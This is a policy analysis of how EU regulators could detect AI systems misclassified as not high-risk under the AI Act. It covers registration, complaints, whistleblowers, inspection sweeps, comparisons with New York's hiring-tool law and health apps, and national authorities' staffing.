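An authority needs "sufficient reason" to suspect a particular system before it can open a formal evaluation. That reason may come from its own checks, a database entry, a complaint, an incident report, or a tip from a whistleblower, an equality body or a newspaper. But most of the duties that would produce such clues apply only to high-risk systems. A provider that wrongly treats its system as low-risk is still legally bound by those duties but doesn't carry them out, so it never produces much of the evidence that would reveal its mistake.

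### What the EU database contains

Under the amended rules in the European Commission's *Article 49*, the EU database will list high-risk Annex III systems as well as exempted systems, and public bodies must register their use of the high-risk ones. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU database.

The first draft of the Omnibus, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would have ended registration for exempted systems. Their providers would only have had to hand over their written assessment on request. Because an authority can request an assessment only if it knows that the system exists, a wrongly claimed exemption would have been about as hard to find as an undeclared system. There is still a fair argument for the change, since a rightly exempt system poses little risk and registration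 adds work for small companies.

Parliament and the Council restored the duty to register in their deal of May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026). The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". As a concession to the Commission, the legislators shortened the form. The original version, in *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, included a summary of the grounds for the exemption and a field for the member states where the system was available. The legislators deleted both.

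Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a provider claiming that its system is exempt from high-risk status gives its name and contact details, those of any representative, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the exemption condition it relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. The entry for a high-risk system also covers the system's input data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and, outside policing and migration, the instructions for use.

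An official can learn a fair amount from the short version, because it shows that the provider accepts that Annex III applies and includes a claim the official can test. Suppose the company with the CV tool claims the condition for narrow procedural tasks but describes the purpose as "finding the most suitable candidates". That contradiction gives the official enough reason to open a case. Providers will presumably learn to avoid such contradictions by writing vaguer descriptions.

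The entry does not show whether the system profiles people, how far recruiters rely on its output or what the provider has changed since it last updated the form. Because the entry no longer has a country field, an official in Lisbon also cannot search for the exempted systems on sale in Portugal and has to work out from each provider's website whether it sells there.

A missing entry is weaker evidence. The system may have been on sale before 2 December 2027 and unchanged since, it may belong in a national register, or the provider may be right that Annex III does not apply. But if a product page advertises candidate rankings and the database has no entry for the product, an official has good reason to ask questions. To find such cases, officials have to start with products on the market and check whether they are in the database.

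Outsiders cannot make that comparison for policing, migration and border control, because those entries go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. Even they see less there, since the entry for an exempted system leaves out the exemption condition. (The rule still refers to the country field that the Omnibus deleted.)

The database will also start almost empty, and after December 2027 it will fill only as providers launch new systems or change old ones significantly.

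### Which signals survive a wrong classification?

The table lists the main legal sources of information and what happens to each when a company wrongly treats a system as not high-risk.

| Signal | Who provides it | After a wrong classification |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry, Article 49 | Provider | Short entry for a declared exemption, none for undeclared or repurposed systems |
| Registration of use, Article 49 | Public bodies as deployers | Lost |
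| Notice to workers before workplace use, Article 26(7) | Employer | Lost |
| Notice to people about whom the system helps decide, Article 26(11) | Deployer | Lost |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | Some deployers | Lost |
| Serious incident report, Article 73 | Provider | Lost |
| Explanation of a decision, Article 86 | Deployer | Lost |
| Notice of a chatbot or emotion recognition, Article 50 | Provider or deployer | Survives |
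| Complaint, Article 85 | Anyone | Survives |
| Whistleblower's report, Article 87 | Workers and other insiders | Survives |

The loss of the two notices probably does the most damage, because people who don't know that software assessed them have no reason to complain. The right to an explanation would be their next source of help, but it too covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. *Section 4*, a page of the information site euaiact.com, calls the Act's remedies the most likely source of scrutiny that does not begin with a regulator. That is probably true of correctly classified systems. When a system is misclassified, a rejected applicant can complain but may have nothing to put in the complaint.

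Incident reports have the same weakness. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a CV filter that illegally discriminates against women should count. But only providers of high-risk systems must report incidents. An employer that has repurposed a general assistant must report as its new provider, but will rarely know this. A compliant company's report can still help indirectly by prompting an authority to look at similar products from competitors.

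Data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask about significant decisions that a company takes solely by automated means, however the AI Act classifies the software. In a February 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. This doesn't help much in recruitment, where employers will usually say that a person made the decision.

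### Insiders, equality bodies and reporters

Whistleblowers are the most promising source on deliberate misclassification. A sales manager may have seen a presentation advertising candidate rankings, and a developer may have read an email proposing to call the product workflow software. These documents would also help an authority prove the intent that Article 80 requires for a fine. An employer's staff can also expose repurposed systems, because they know which program they load applications into.

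The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. They can go straight to an authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Act gives ordinary complainants no such deadlines. But an employee who has never heard of Annex III won't recognise a misclassification as a breach.

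Equality bodies and other rights authorities hear from people who believe that an employer, a bank or a public office has discriminated against them, and their own powers do not depend on how a provider classified its software. Since the Omnibus amended Article 77 of the Act, they request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company where necessary, and the two authorities must exchange information. The amended article no longer limits these requests to high-risk Annex III systems, but this is of limited help because an undeclared system will have almost none of the documents that the Act requires. Rights authorities can also ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests, but only of high-risk systems.

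Nobody yet knows how well the two kinds of authority will work together. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists their roles in enforcing fundamental rights among the open questions. An equality body may well settle a discrimination case without telling the AI authority which product was involved.

Reporters and campaign groups are best placed to expose systems in public administration, where they can use freedom-of-information requests and court cases. In the Netherlands, a coalition of civil-society groups sued the state over SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible benefit fraud, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped its use. Product-safety law requires authorities to consider media reports as well as complaints when they choose what to check.

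### What happens to complaints?

Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain under Article 85. *EU AI Act Decoded*, from the law firm Steptoe, stresses that this includes companies and associations. In the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, authorities take complaints "into account" and handle them under their own procedures. The article gives complainants no right to a decision.

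The right to complain was added after the Commission's 2021 draft, which *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised for lacking any "bottom-up force" against weak enforcement. The paper also criticised data protection enforcement, where people could complain but authorities often failed to act. It recommended a rule from the EU's Timber Regulation that required authorities to accept "substantiated concerns" from civil society and try to check the companies involved. The final Act did not impose as strong a duty.

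Data protection is still the best available test of how complaints work. The European Commission reported in 2024 that the national authorities together received more than 100,000 GDPR complaints a year and had issued about 6,680 fines since the law took effect in 2018, or roughly one fine for every 80 complaints. In January 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb calculated that 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. noyb files many complaints itself and has an interest in showing that authorities do too little, but its figure is close to the rate from the Commission's totals.

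An EU-wide figure for the share of complaints that lead to an investigation would mean little because national authorities count investigations differently, but French figures give an idea of the scale. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, received 17,772 complaints in 2024, carried out 321 inspections and took 331 corrective measures, including 87 sanctions. Even if every inspection had started with a complaint, fewer than 2% of complaints would have led to one.

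These percentages are a poor guide to detection. An authority can confirm a breach and settle the matter with a letter, which counts as detection but doesn't appear in fine statistics. Cross-border cases also take years, which reduces the number of fines so far. On the other hand, some of the fines came from the authorities' own investigations, so the share of complaints that led to a fine is lower than 1.3%.

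The figures are hard to apply to AI mainly because GDPR complaints tend to concern things people can see, such as marketing emails, a neighbour's camera or a company that ignores a request for data. A job applicant whom software has ranked 340th out of 400 gets only a rejection. Complaints about misclassified AI will probably be rarer than GDPR complaints and identify a product less often.

The people whom misclassified AI systems could harm most are also among the least likely to complain. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' second EU-MIDIS survey, published in 2017, covered more than 25,000 people with immigrant or minority backgrounds. Only 12% of those who had experienced discrimination because of their ethnic or immigrant background had reported the latest incident. Most of them had at least noticed the unfair treatment, which is harder when a program decides how people are treated.

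Complainants also gain little for themselves. The Act doesn't guarantee them compensation, as *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out, so they have to sue under other laws to get it.

### A refused loan and a benefits scandal

In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man credit for an online purchase. When he asked why, he learned that the decision rested on a statistical score. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to the national equality tribunal. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, recounts the outcome in *Automating Society* (2019). The lender had scored him by sex, first language, age and place of residence without looking at his own credit history, and it would have approved a woman or a Swedish speaker in his position. In 2018 the tribunal prohibited the method and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine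 if it continued.

One complaint ended a practice that affected every applicant. It succeeded because the man obtained an explanation and an ombudsman took over the legal work. Credit scoring is now an Annex III use, but if a lender treated such a score as outside Annex III, an applicant like him would have to get an explanation through data protection law.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model that the tax administration used from 2013 to select benefit applications for closer checks. The model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, as Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It was one part of a harsh anti-fraud policy under which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back sums that ruined many of them.

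Many parents filed objections and went to court, and the lawyer Eva González Pérez fought for one group of them from 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of some 230 families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax administration, warned superiors in a memo that the agency had wronged parents, but the memo did not become public until 2020. The parents complained about stopped payments and repayment demands, but not about the model, because they did not know it existed.

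The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pieced the story together from 2018 onward, and their reports on the use of nationality led the Dutch data protection authority to investigate. In July 2020 it concluded that the tax administration had processed nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million that December, when the model was eight years old.

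A tax office could plausibly misclassify the same model under the AI Act. It could claim the exemption for preparatory tasks by saying that the software only prepares files for officials, who make every decision. The claim would fail because the model profiles people, but someone would have to read the entry and check. If the office instead treated the model as outside Annex III, parents would again see only the stopped payments.

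### Why authorities should still want complaints

Complaints bring an authority the complainant's knowledge with little work on its part, and it can decide how much effort each one deserves. Under the GDPR, authorities have to handle every complaint. *GDPR in practice* (2024), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reports that staff across the EU said the volume left them too little time for their own investigations. AI authorities have a weaker duty under Article 85 of the AI Act, so they can quickly set aside trivial complaints, but also serious ones.

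Complaints also supply the evidence an authority most needs against an undeclared system, which is evidence of harm, because it lets the authority use the strict procedure in Article 79. Rejected applicants might together have such evidence about an unregistered CV-ranking tool, while an official who finds the tool online may not.

Organisations can detect much that individuals cannot. A trade union can compare the experiences of hundreds of applicants, and a consumer group can test a lender with invented customers. Each can complain in its own name. The Act also allows approved consumer organisations to bring collective lawsuits to protect consumers, but people seeking work or benefits often don't count as consumers.

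Competitors may be the best complainants. A company that has paid for conformity assessment and a quality-management system loses sales to one that has skipped both. The compliant company knows the market, and it can recognise a ranking feature in a rival's product demonstration and look up whether the rival has registered. Its motives are selfish, but an authority can check the facts for itself.

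### Where people can complain

The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Yet in April 2026 that page named national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those eight were awaiting final approval. The entries for France, Germany and Poland were among those left blank. A country with a blank entry could still have made preparations. For example, *Market surveillance*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, already describes how an authority follows up complaints and uses them to plan inspections.

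When the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, Denmark had not settled which authorities would supervise them, because a bill on the subject had lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The ministry promised to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

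The AI Office receives complaints about the systems it supervises, and it can use its investigative powers in response to a complaint before it formally opens a case. It has also run an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025. Because the national authority supervises the recruiter and the AI Office supervises OpenAI, an applicant whom a recruiter ranked with ChatGPT may need to complain to both. Few applicants will know that, so one authority may learn of the problem only if the other passes the complaint on.

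## What do proactive inspections find that complaints miss?

An authority that runs its own checks can find a system that has harmed nobody yet, or one whose victims don't know it exists. Regulators that check online prices, toys and medical software usually find many breaches in what they examine, but they examine a tiny share of what is on sale and rarely pick it at random.

### Choosing what to check, and checking it

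Random sampling is the best way to learn how common misclassification is. Officials would list every recruitment tool on sale in their country, pick 50 at random and examine each one. If 12 were misclassified, the true share on the list would probably lie between 14% and 37%. But nobody has such a list, and most of the 50 inspections would find no misclassification.

In risk-based targeting, inspectors check the tools they expect to be in breach, such as those that advertise candidate scores but have no entry in the EU database. They find more breaches per hour this way, but they learn little about the tools they skip. In a sector sweep, authorities in many countries use a common checklist to check the same kind of product during the same few weeks.

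Officials can then examine what they have chosen in several ways, each better suited to some kinds of misclassified system than to others. In a test purchase, an official poses as a customer and tries the product. In web scanning, software collects product pages and searches them for signs of a breach. Officials can also send questionnaires asking deployers, such as employers, banks and public bodies, which tools they use and what for.

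| Method | Declared exemption | Undeclared system | Repurposed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test purchase | Shows whether the product still matches its registration | Shows what the product does, if an outsider can buy it | Finds nothing, because the product itself is lawful |
| Web scanning | Finds contradictions between the entry and the product page | Finds products that advertise an Annex III use | Finds little, unless the deployer describes its practice in public |
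| Questionnaire to deployers | Shows how far users rely on the output | Can find tools built in-house or for one customer | Can find the system, if the deployer answers honestly |

### New York's law on hiring tools

The closest test of these methods on AI comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for race and gender bias, post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tools. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day. As under the AI Act, the regulated company decides whether the law covers it, but in New York that company is the employer, not the software's maker.

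For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell students to look for these documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each search. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample was mostly companies that hire university graduates, so the share may differ for shops and warehouses.

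The State Comptroller, New York State's elected auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps partly because complaints had trouble getting through. When auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

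In its one proactive exercise, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. If all 17 were real, the department had found about 6% of the breaches in the documents it reviewed.

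That figure needs some caution because the auditors called the breaches potential, several could concern one company, and the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department also declined to investigate all 17 fully, so nobody has settled who was right. Still, a gap that wide suggests that an authority can examine a violation without recognising it. Checking an Article 6(3) assessment is harder than checking whether a bias audit contains the required figures.

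All 32 companies had published an audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and not the far larger group that had published nothing. The Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover, which the department did not routinely do.

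*Null Compliance* describes a law without proactive investigatory powers, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but it refused to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, citing its resources. The city has since expanded the department's budget and staff and given it a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more data-driven investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

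### Why a missing audit proved nothing

The Cornell study could not determine how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer might have no such tool, or use one without having heard of the law. It might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. Some employers might have emailed the notice to applicants, posted the documents where nobody could find them, or commissioned an audit without publishing the results. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to which employer. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

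The law's definition causes much of the trouble. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use it. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* notes that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that replied to emails sent for the study, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

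The AI Act gives inspectors a better starting point, because classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider sets, not on how each recruiter uses the system. The New York problem returns when a provider can plausibly claim the Article 6(3) exemption, because the argument is then about whether the output "materially influences" a decision. It also returns when systems are repurposed, because only the employer knows what its staff do with a general assistant.

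Public data from the app stores do not readily show which health apps are, or should be, registered as medical devices, as *Can Apple and Google continue as health app gatekeepers* points out. One remedy is to make developers declare whether their app is a regulated medical device. Apple now requires this for health and medical apps and will show the answer on the product page, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026). Developers can still give a false answer.

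The AI Act has no such question for a provider that denies that Annex III applies. An authority can ask one itself by writing to every seller of recruitment software it can find to check whether the product ranks applicants. A provider that had been relying on a convenient reading of Annex III would then have to commit to it in writing, and misleading an authority is an offence in itself.

Questionnaires produce flattering answers, though. In the EDPB's coordinated action on the right of access in 2024, 32 data protection authorities gathered answers from 1,185 organisations, and two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. The organisations were largely describing their own conduct to their regulator. New York City likewise relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*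 (2026). The city's latest annual report documents a record number of tools, but readers can't tell from that number how many are missing.

### What European sweeps have found

European authorities have been looking for hidden breaches in ordinary goods and shops for longer than in AI systems. According to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), authorities from 25 countries checked 314 online traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales, and 30% had presented discounts incorrectly. A trader must base a discount on the lowest price of the previous 30 days. Few shoppers record past prices, so few could have known to complain.

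The same sweep shows how much a rate depends on what officials count. *EU-wide sweep reveals widespread issues in online discount practices* (The Business Picture, 2026) reports that officials in Malta checked 225 prices at eight traders and found 30 wrong, or 13%. It puts the EU total at 356 traders. A shop with one wrong price among fifty counts as a failure in the share of shops with errors but barely changes the share of prices that are wrong. If AI authorities report the share of providers with at least one misclassified system, the number will look worse than the share of systems that are misclassified.

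Some product tests expose breaches that no buyer could see. Market surveillance authorities from 13 countries had laboratories test 173 cheap electronic gadgets for banned substances, such as plasticisers in cable insulation. Mediaconnect's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* reports that 49 of the 69 gadgets bought online failed (71%), against 37 of the 104 from shops (36%). The combined failure rate of about half would have been much higher if the authorities had bought all the gadgets online.

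The gap between a dedicated inspection campaign and ordinary operations was widest in customs. Between April and June 2025, officials examined 20,000 toys and small electronic goods that sellers outside the EU had sent directly to buyers. More than half broke EU product rules, and laboratories judged 84% of the items they tested to be dangerous, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). In ordinary operations, customs officers identify only 1.2 non-compliant items per million small parcels, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small non-compliant parcels*. Most of the difference arises because officers inspect very few of the parcels.

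In 2025 customs authorities inspected 387,588 of about six billion items entering the EU, or 65 per million, down from 203 per million in 2022. They refused entry to 15% of inspected items, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union*. That is fewer than 10 per million imported items. Even if only one imported item in twenty broke the rules, customs would have stopped about one in 5,000 of the items that did.

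AI authorities should do much better than customs, because one decision about a CV-ranking tool applies to all its customers, while customs has to catch each parcel separately.

### Why hit rates overstate the general rate

Suppose 1,000 recruitment tools are on sale in a country and 150 of them are misclassified. Officials check 100 that look suspicious, judge each one correctly and find that 60 are misclassified. The other 90 misclassified tools are among the 900 they don't check. Their coverage is 10%, their hit rate is 60% and their detection rate is 40%. Only 15% of all the tools are misclassified, so a newspaper that reported "60% of recruitment tools break the law" would overstate the rate fourfold.

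Real inspection campaigns check selected products, so their results don't represent the whole market. The 20,000 customs checks concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, according to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*. Those four account for more than 90% of small parcels entering the EU, so the results are informative about parcels but not about goods sold in shops. The *Final report CASP 2024*, on the EU's joint product-testing campaign, covers 656 samples, including baby soothers and mini heaters, and warns that they do not represent the EU market in a statistically robust way. In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards reports in its *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* that 464 of the 583 products tested in 2024–25 were non-compliant. That rate, about 80%, is implausibly high for all goods on British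 shelves, so the testers presumably chose products they had reason to doubt.

A hit rate can also understate non-compliance, because it depends on the inspectors' skill. New York's department found one breach among 32 companies, a hit rate of 3%. In the EU's customs figures for 2025, the most successful countries identified non-compliant products at 384 times the rate of the least successful. Differences in imports surely don't explain the whole gap.

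### Health apps without approval

Misclassified medical software is the best European parallel to a misclassified AI system. An app is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the maker normally decides whether its app meets this definition. For example, an app that interprets blood-pressure readings may need approval, but a fitness tracker does not.

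*The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification* (Freyer, Wrona and colleagues, 2024) started from the 50 most popular free and paid apps in the medical and fitness categories of the Apple and Google stores in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The 863 apps were narrowed down to 69 health apps with game-like features such as points or badges. An expert panel then assessed each one under EU medical device law and decided that 32 were not medical devices. Seven already had approval. Of the remaining 30, the panel considered 20 to be medical devices and 10 possible ones.

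Excluding doubtful cases, 27 apps were medical devices, and 20 of them (74%) were on sale without any approval, although EU device rules had covered software for over a decade by then. That share is well above the 50% assumed in the high estimate of misclassified AI systems. However, the sample is small, and popular apps with points and badges may not resemble other medical software, let alone recruitment tools sold to businesses. Of the 21 apps available in both stores, 4 were definitely or possibly on sale without the required approval, compared with 14 of the 21 available only on Android.

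The four experts also disagreed with one another about whether an app was a medical device at all, even with time to study each one. Their agreement was only "fair", scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI authority can therefore expect providers to contest many of its conclusions, sometimes with good arguments.

### What stays invisible from outside

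Advertising counts as evidence of a system's purpose, so a sweep of recruitment software could work much like the sweep of discounts. Each authority would check product pages, then the EU database, then the product itself.

Such a sweep can't find many of the systems Annex III covers. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model has no reason to advertise it, and a welfare office may use software that a contractor wrote for it alone. To find these systems, an authority has to question the deployer or visit its offices, and it first needs a reason to pick that bank or welfare office over hundreds of others.

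An inspector also can't see from outside how people use the output. A provider may describe a tool as a filing aid that only sorts applications, while recruiters never open anything below the top twenty. If the recruiters developed that habit on their own, an inspector can find it only at the employer, through interviews and usage logs, which take time and the employer's cooperation.

### Screening with language models

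Web pages are easy to collect, so an authority could have a language model read thousands a day to find products advertised for an Annex III use, then compare the results with the EU database. Job advertisements would reveal some deployers, because employers occasionally tell applicants that software will assess them or ask for experience with a named screening tool. Public tenders may be the richest source, because the EU publishes larger contract notices in one online journal and buyers have to describe what the software should do, even when the system will never appear in a catalogue.

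As far as public reporting shows, no market surveillance authority has used a language model to look for misclassified AI systems. Regulators have automated simpler searches. The European Commission runs a web crawler that looks for online offers of products already reported as dangerous, and Poland's consumer protection authority, UOKiK, uses software that flags unfair clauses in consumer contracts for its staff to check. Both tools look for things officials have seen before. Descriptions of misclassified AI systems have no standard wording, so the software would have to judge what each product is for.

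The appliedAI Institute for Europe came closest to a proactive inspection when it used a language model to sort German startups' products. It was measuring the market and had no power to investigate anyone, but an authority could do the same for one sector and write to every company with a high-risk use and no registration. The method would be weakest on the Article 6(3) exemption, where the AI assistants that Virgolin and colleagues tested also did worst.

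False alarms would take up much of the officials' time. Suppose a model reads 10,000 product pages, of which 200 advertise an undeclared high-risk use. It catches 180 of these and wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the others, so only 27% of its 670 flags are correct. If an official spends half an hour on each flag, the false ones take 245 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work, before any casework begins. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save about five weeks. By comparison, a model that caught all 200 pages would add only 20 correct flags.

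People produce false alarms at a similar rate when they search broadly. In New York, the students had instructions to record anything that might be relevant, and only 31% of the documents they identified as bias audits were audits. The rest included privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports. A second, stricter reading by another model would remove some errors with little extra work. Starting with software directories that already group recruitment or credit products would do the same, because a larger share of those pages would be relevant.

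Providers will also adapt their wording once they know that authorities scan for it. Medical software provides an example. *CE Accreditation and Barriers to CE Marking of Pediatric Drug Calculators* reports replies from 20 developers of apps that calculate children's drug doses, none of whom had CE marking for their app. Eight argued that their app was not a medical device, some by calling it a "reference" or "educational" tool. Many of the apps' licence terms contained the same disclaimer. Two developers said they knew their apps were medical devices.

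Rewording can even be lawful. ORCHA, a company that reviews health apps, cites American guidance from January 2026 under which an app that claims to treat depression is a medical device, but one that helps people with depression "maintain" coping skills is not subject to active enforcement. The Commission's draft guidelines leave less room for this because a system's capabilities also count. A vendor could still replace "ranks your candidates" with "organises your hiring workflow" on its website, and a scanner would probably miss the page.

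The vendor would then have to explain the ranking feature in sales calls, user manuals and demonstrations, because recruiters won't pay for a feature they don't know about. An authority can reach these with a test account or a demand for documents. Public archives also often keep old versions of web pages. If a provider deleted every mention of ranking in November 2027 but left the product unchanged, the old and new pages would be useful evidence that it meant to avoid the rules.

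## How many staff and how much money do the national authorities have?

In mid-2026, many EU governments were still deciding which authorities would carry out test purchases, web scans and questionnaires. The most detailed figures on staff and funding come from Germany, where the main authority is due to get 45 posts, perhaps 14 of them for market surveillance specialists.

### Which authorities exist

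By 2 August 2025, each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, reviewed their progress on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had designated both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

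Denmark doesn't really belong among the nine. The tracker includes it because a 2025 law names three market surveillance authorities, but that law covers only the practices that the Act bans. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Olsen, 2025), the then digital minister's presentation of the bill to parliament, describes it that way, and the text on Retsinformation, Denmark's legal database, ties the designations to banned practices. According to a consultation note on eu.dk, a Danish site about the EU, later bills would cover the high-risk rules. The follow-up bill lapsed with the March 2026 election, so no Danish authority yet has the job of looking for misclassified systems. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri told B.T. that companies can't postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect a working authority.

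Germany, which the tracker listed as partly clear, passed its law on 22 July 2026. If Germany replaces Denmark in the count, the total stays at nine. The total may have risen since, because several bills were well advanced in June. Poland's lower house, for example, adopted one on 11 June and sent it to the upper house.

The European Commission's list of national contact points was no more complete. It had eight entries in March, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, and the same number in April.

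*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, which covers the situation in July 2025, found that 21 countries had not submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline. The delays have ordinary causes. French ministries reportedly spent months arguing over which authority would get which powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill, and early elections slowed Germany down.

### One regulator or many

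Some countries give most of the work to a single body. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the contact point. Other countries split supervision by sector, so a financial regulator checks AI in banks and a medicines agency checks AI in medical devices. Kroet (2025) reported in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* that the Irish government considered itself one of the few that were ready.

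The sector model is more common than the centralised one. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, September 2026), from the Irish research centre ADAPT, maps 72 bodies in the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It puts 20 of the 30 countries in the sector model and eight in the centralised one, and classes Bulgaria and Iceland as undecided.

These percentages depend heavily on judgement. Cabas Arráiz counts Austria, Belgium and Estonia as centralised, although none of them had appointed a market surveillance authority by June. His eight centralised countries also include the Netherlands, whose draft law proposes ten sector authorities, but not Cyprus. He probably went by each country's expected lead body, while the Future of Life Institute went by formal designations. His total of 41 market surveillance authorities also looks too low, because Ireland alone has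 designated 15, which would leave 26 for the other 29 countries.

A country's supervisory model determines which authority a provider contacts, but detection depends more on how the country spreads its experts. If it splits 30 AI specialists evenly among 15 authorities, no authority can spare a team for a sweep of recruitment software unless the others lend it people.

### What Article 70 requires

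Article 70 of the Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and the infrastructure to do their work. It sets no minimum budget or number of staff. The authorities must have enough permanent staff who understand AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks in depth, and who know the relevant standards and laws. Governments must review these needs every year.

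Each government also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on its authorities' money and staff and whether they are adequate, and must do so every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, for discussion and possible recommendations. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. Most governments would have had little to report in the first round anyway, since they had not yet decided which authorities to count. The second round is due in August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules start.

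A country that underfunds its authority breaks Article 70, which requires "adequate" resources, but that word is too vague for the Commission to prove a breach easily. The Commission would have to take the government to the Court of Justice and argue about how many inspectors are enough.

### Germany's posts and budget

Germany's main authority is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms, energy and other networks. The government's bill of March 2026, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), planned 33.2 specialist and 9.8 support posts there. Parliament added two specialist posts in June. The budget committee's report, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), gives the final figure as 35.2 specialist and 9.8 support posts, 45 in all.

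The law also gives work to other federal bodies. The table shows how many posts the government or the committee considered necessary. The government published no post numbers for the financial regulator, the anti-discrimination agency or the 16 states, so their figures are calculated from its estimates of working time.

| Body | Posts | Yearly cost | Main task under the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
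| Federal Network Agency | 45 | €13.1 million | Market surveillance, complaints, test environment | Schäfer and colleagues, June 2026 |
| BaFin, the financial regulator | about 20 | €2.1 million, working time only | AI in banks, insurers and other financial firms | Bundesregierung, March 2026 |
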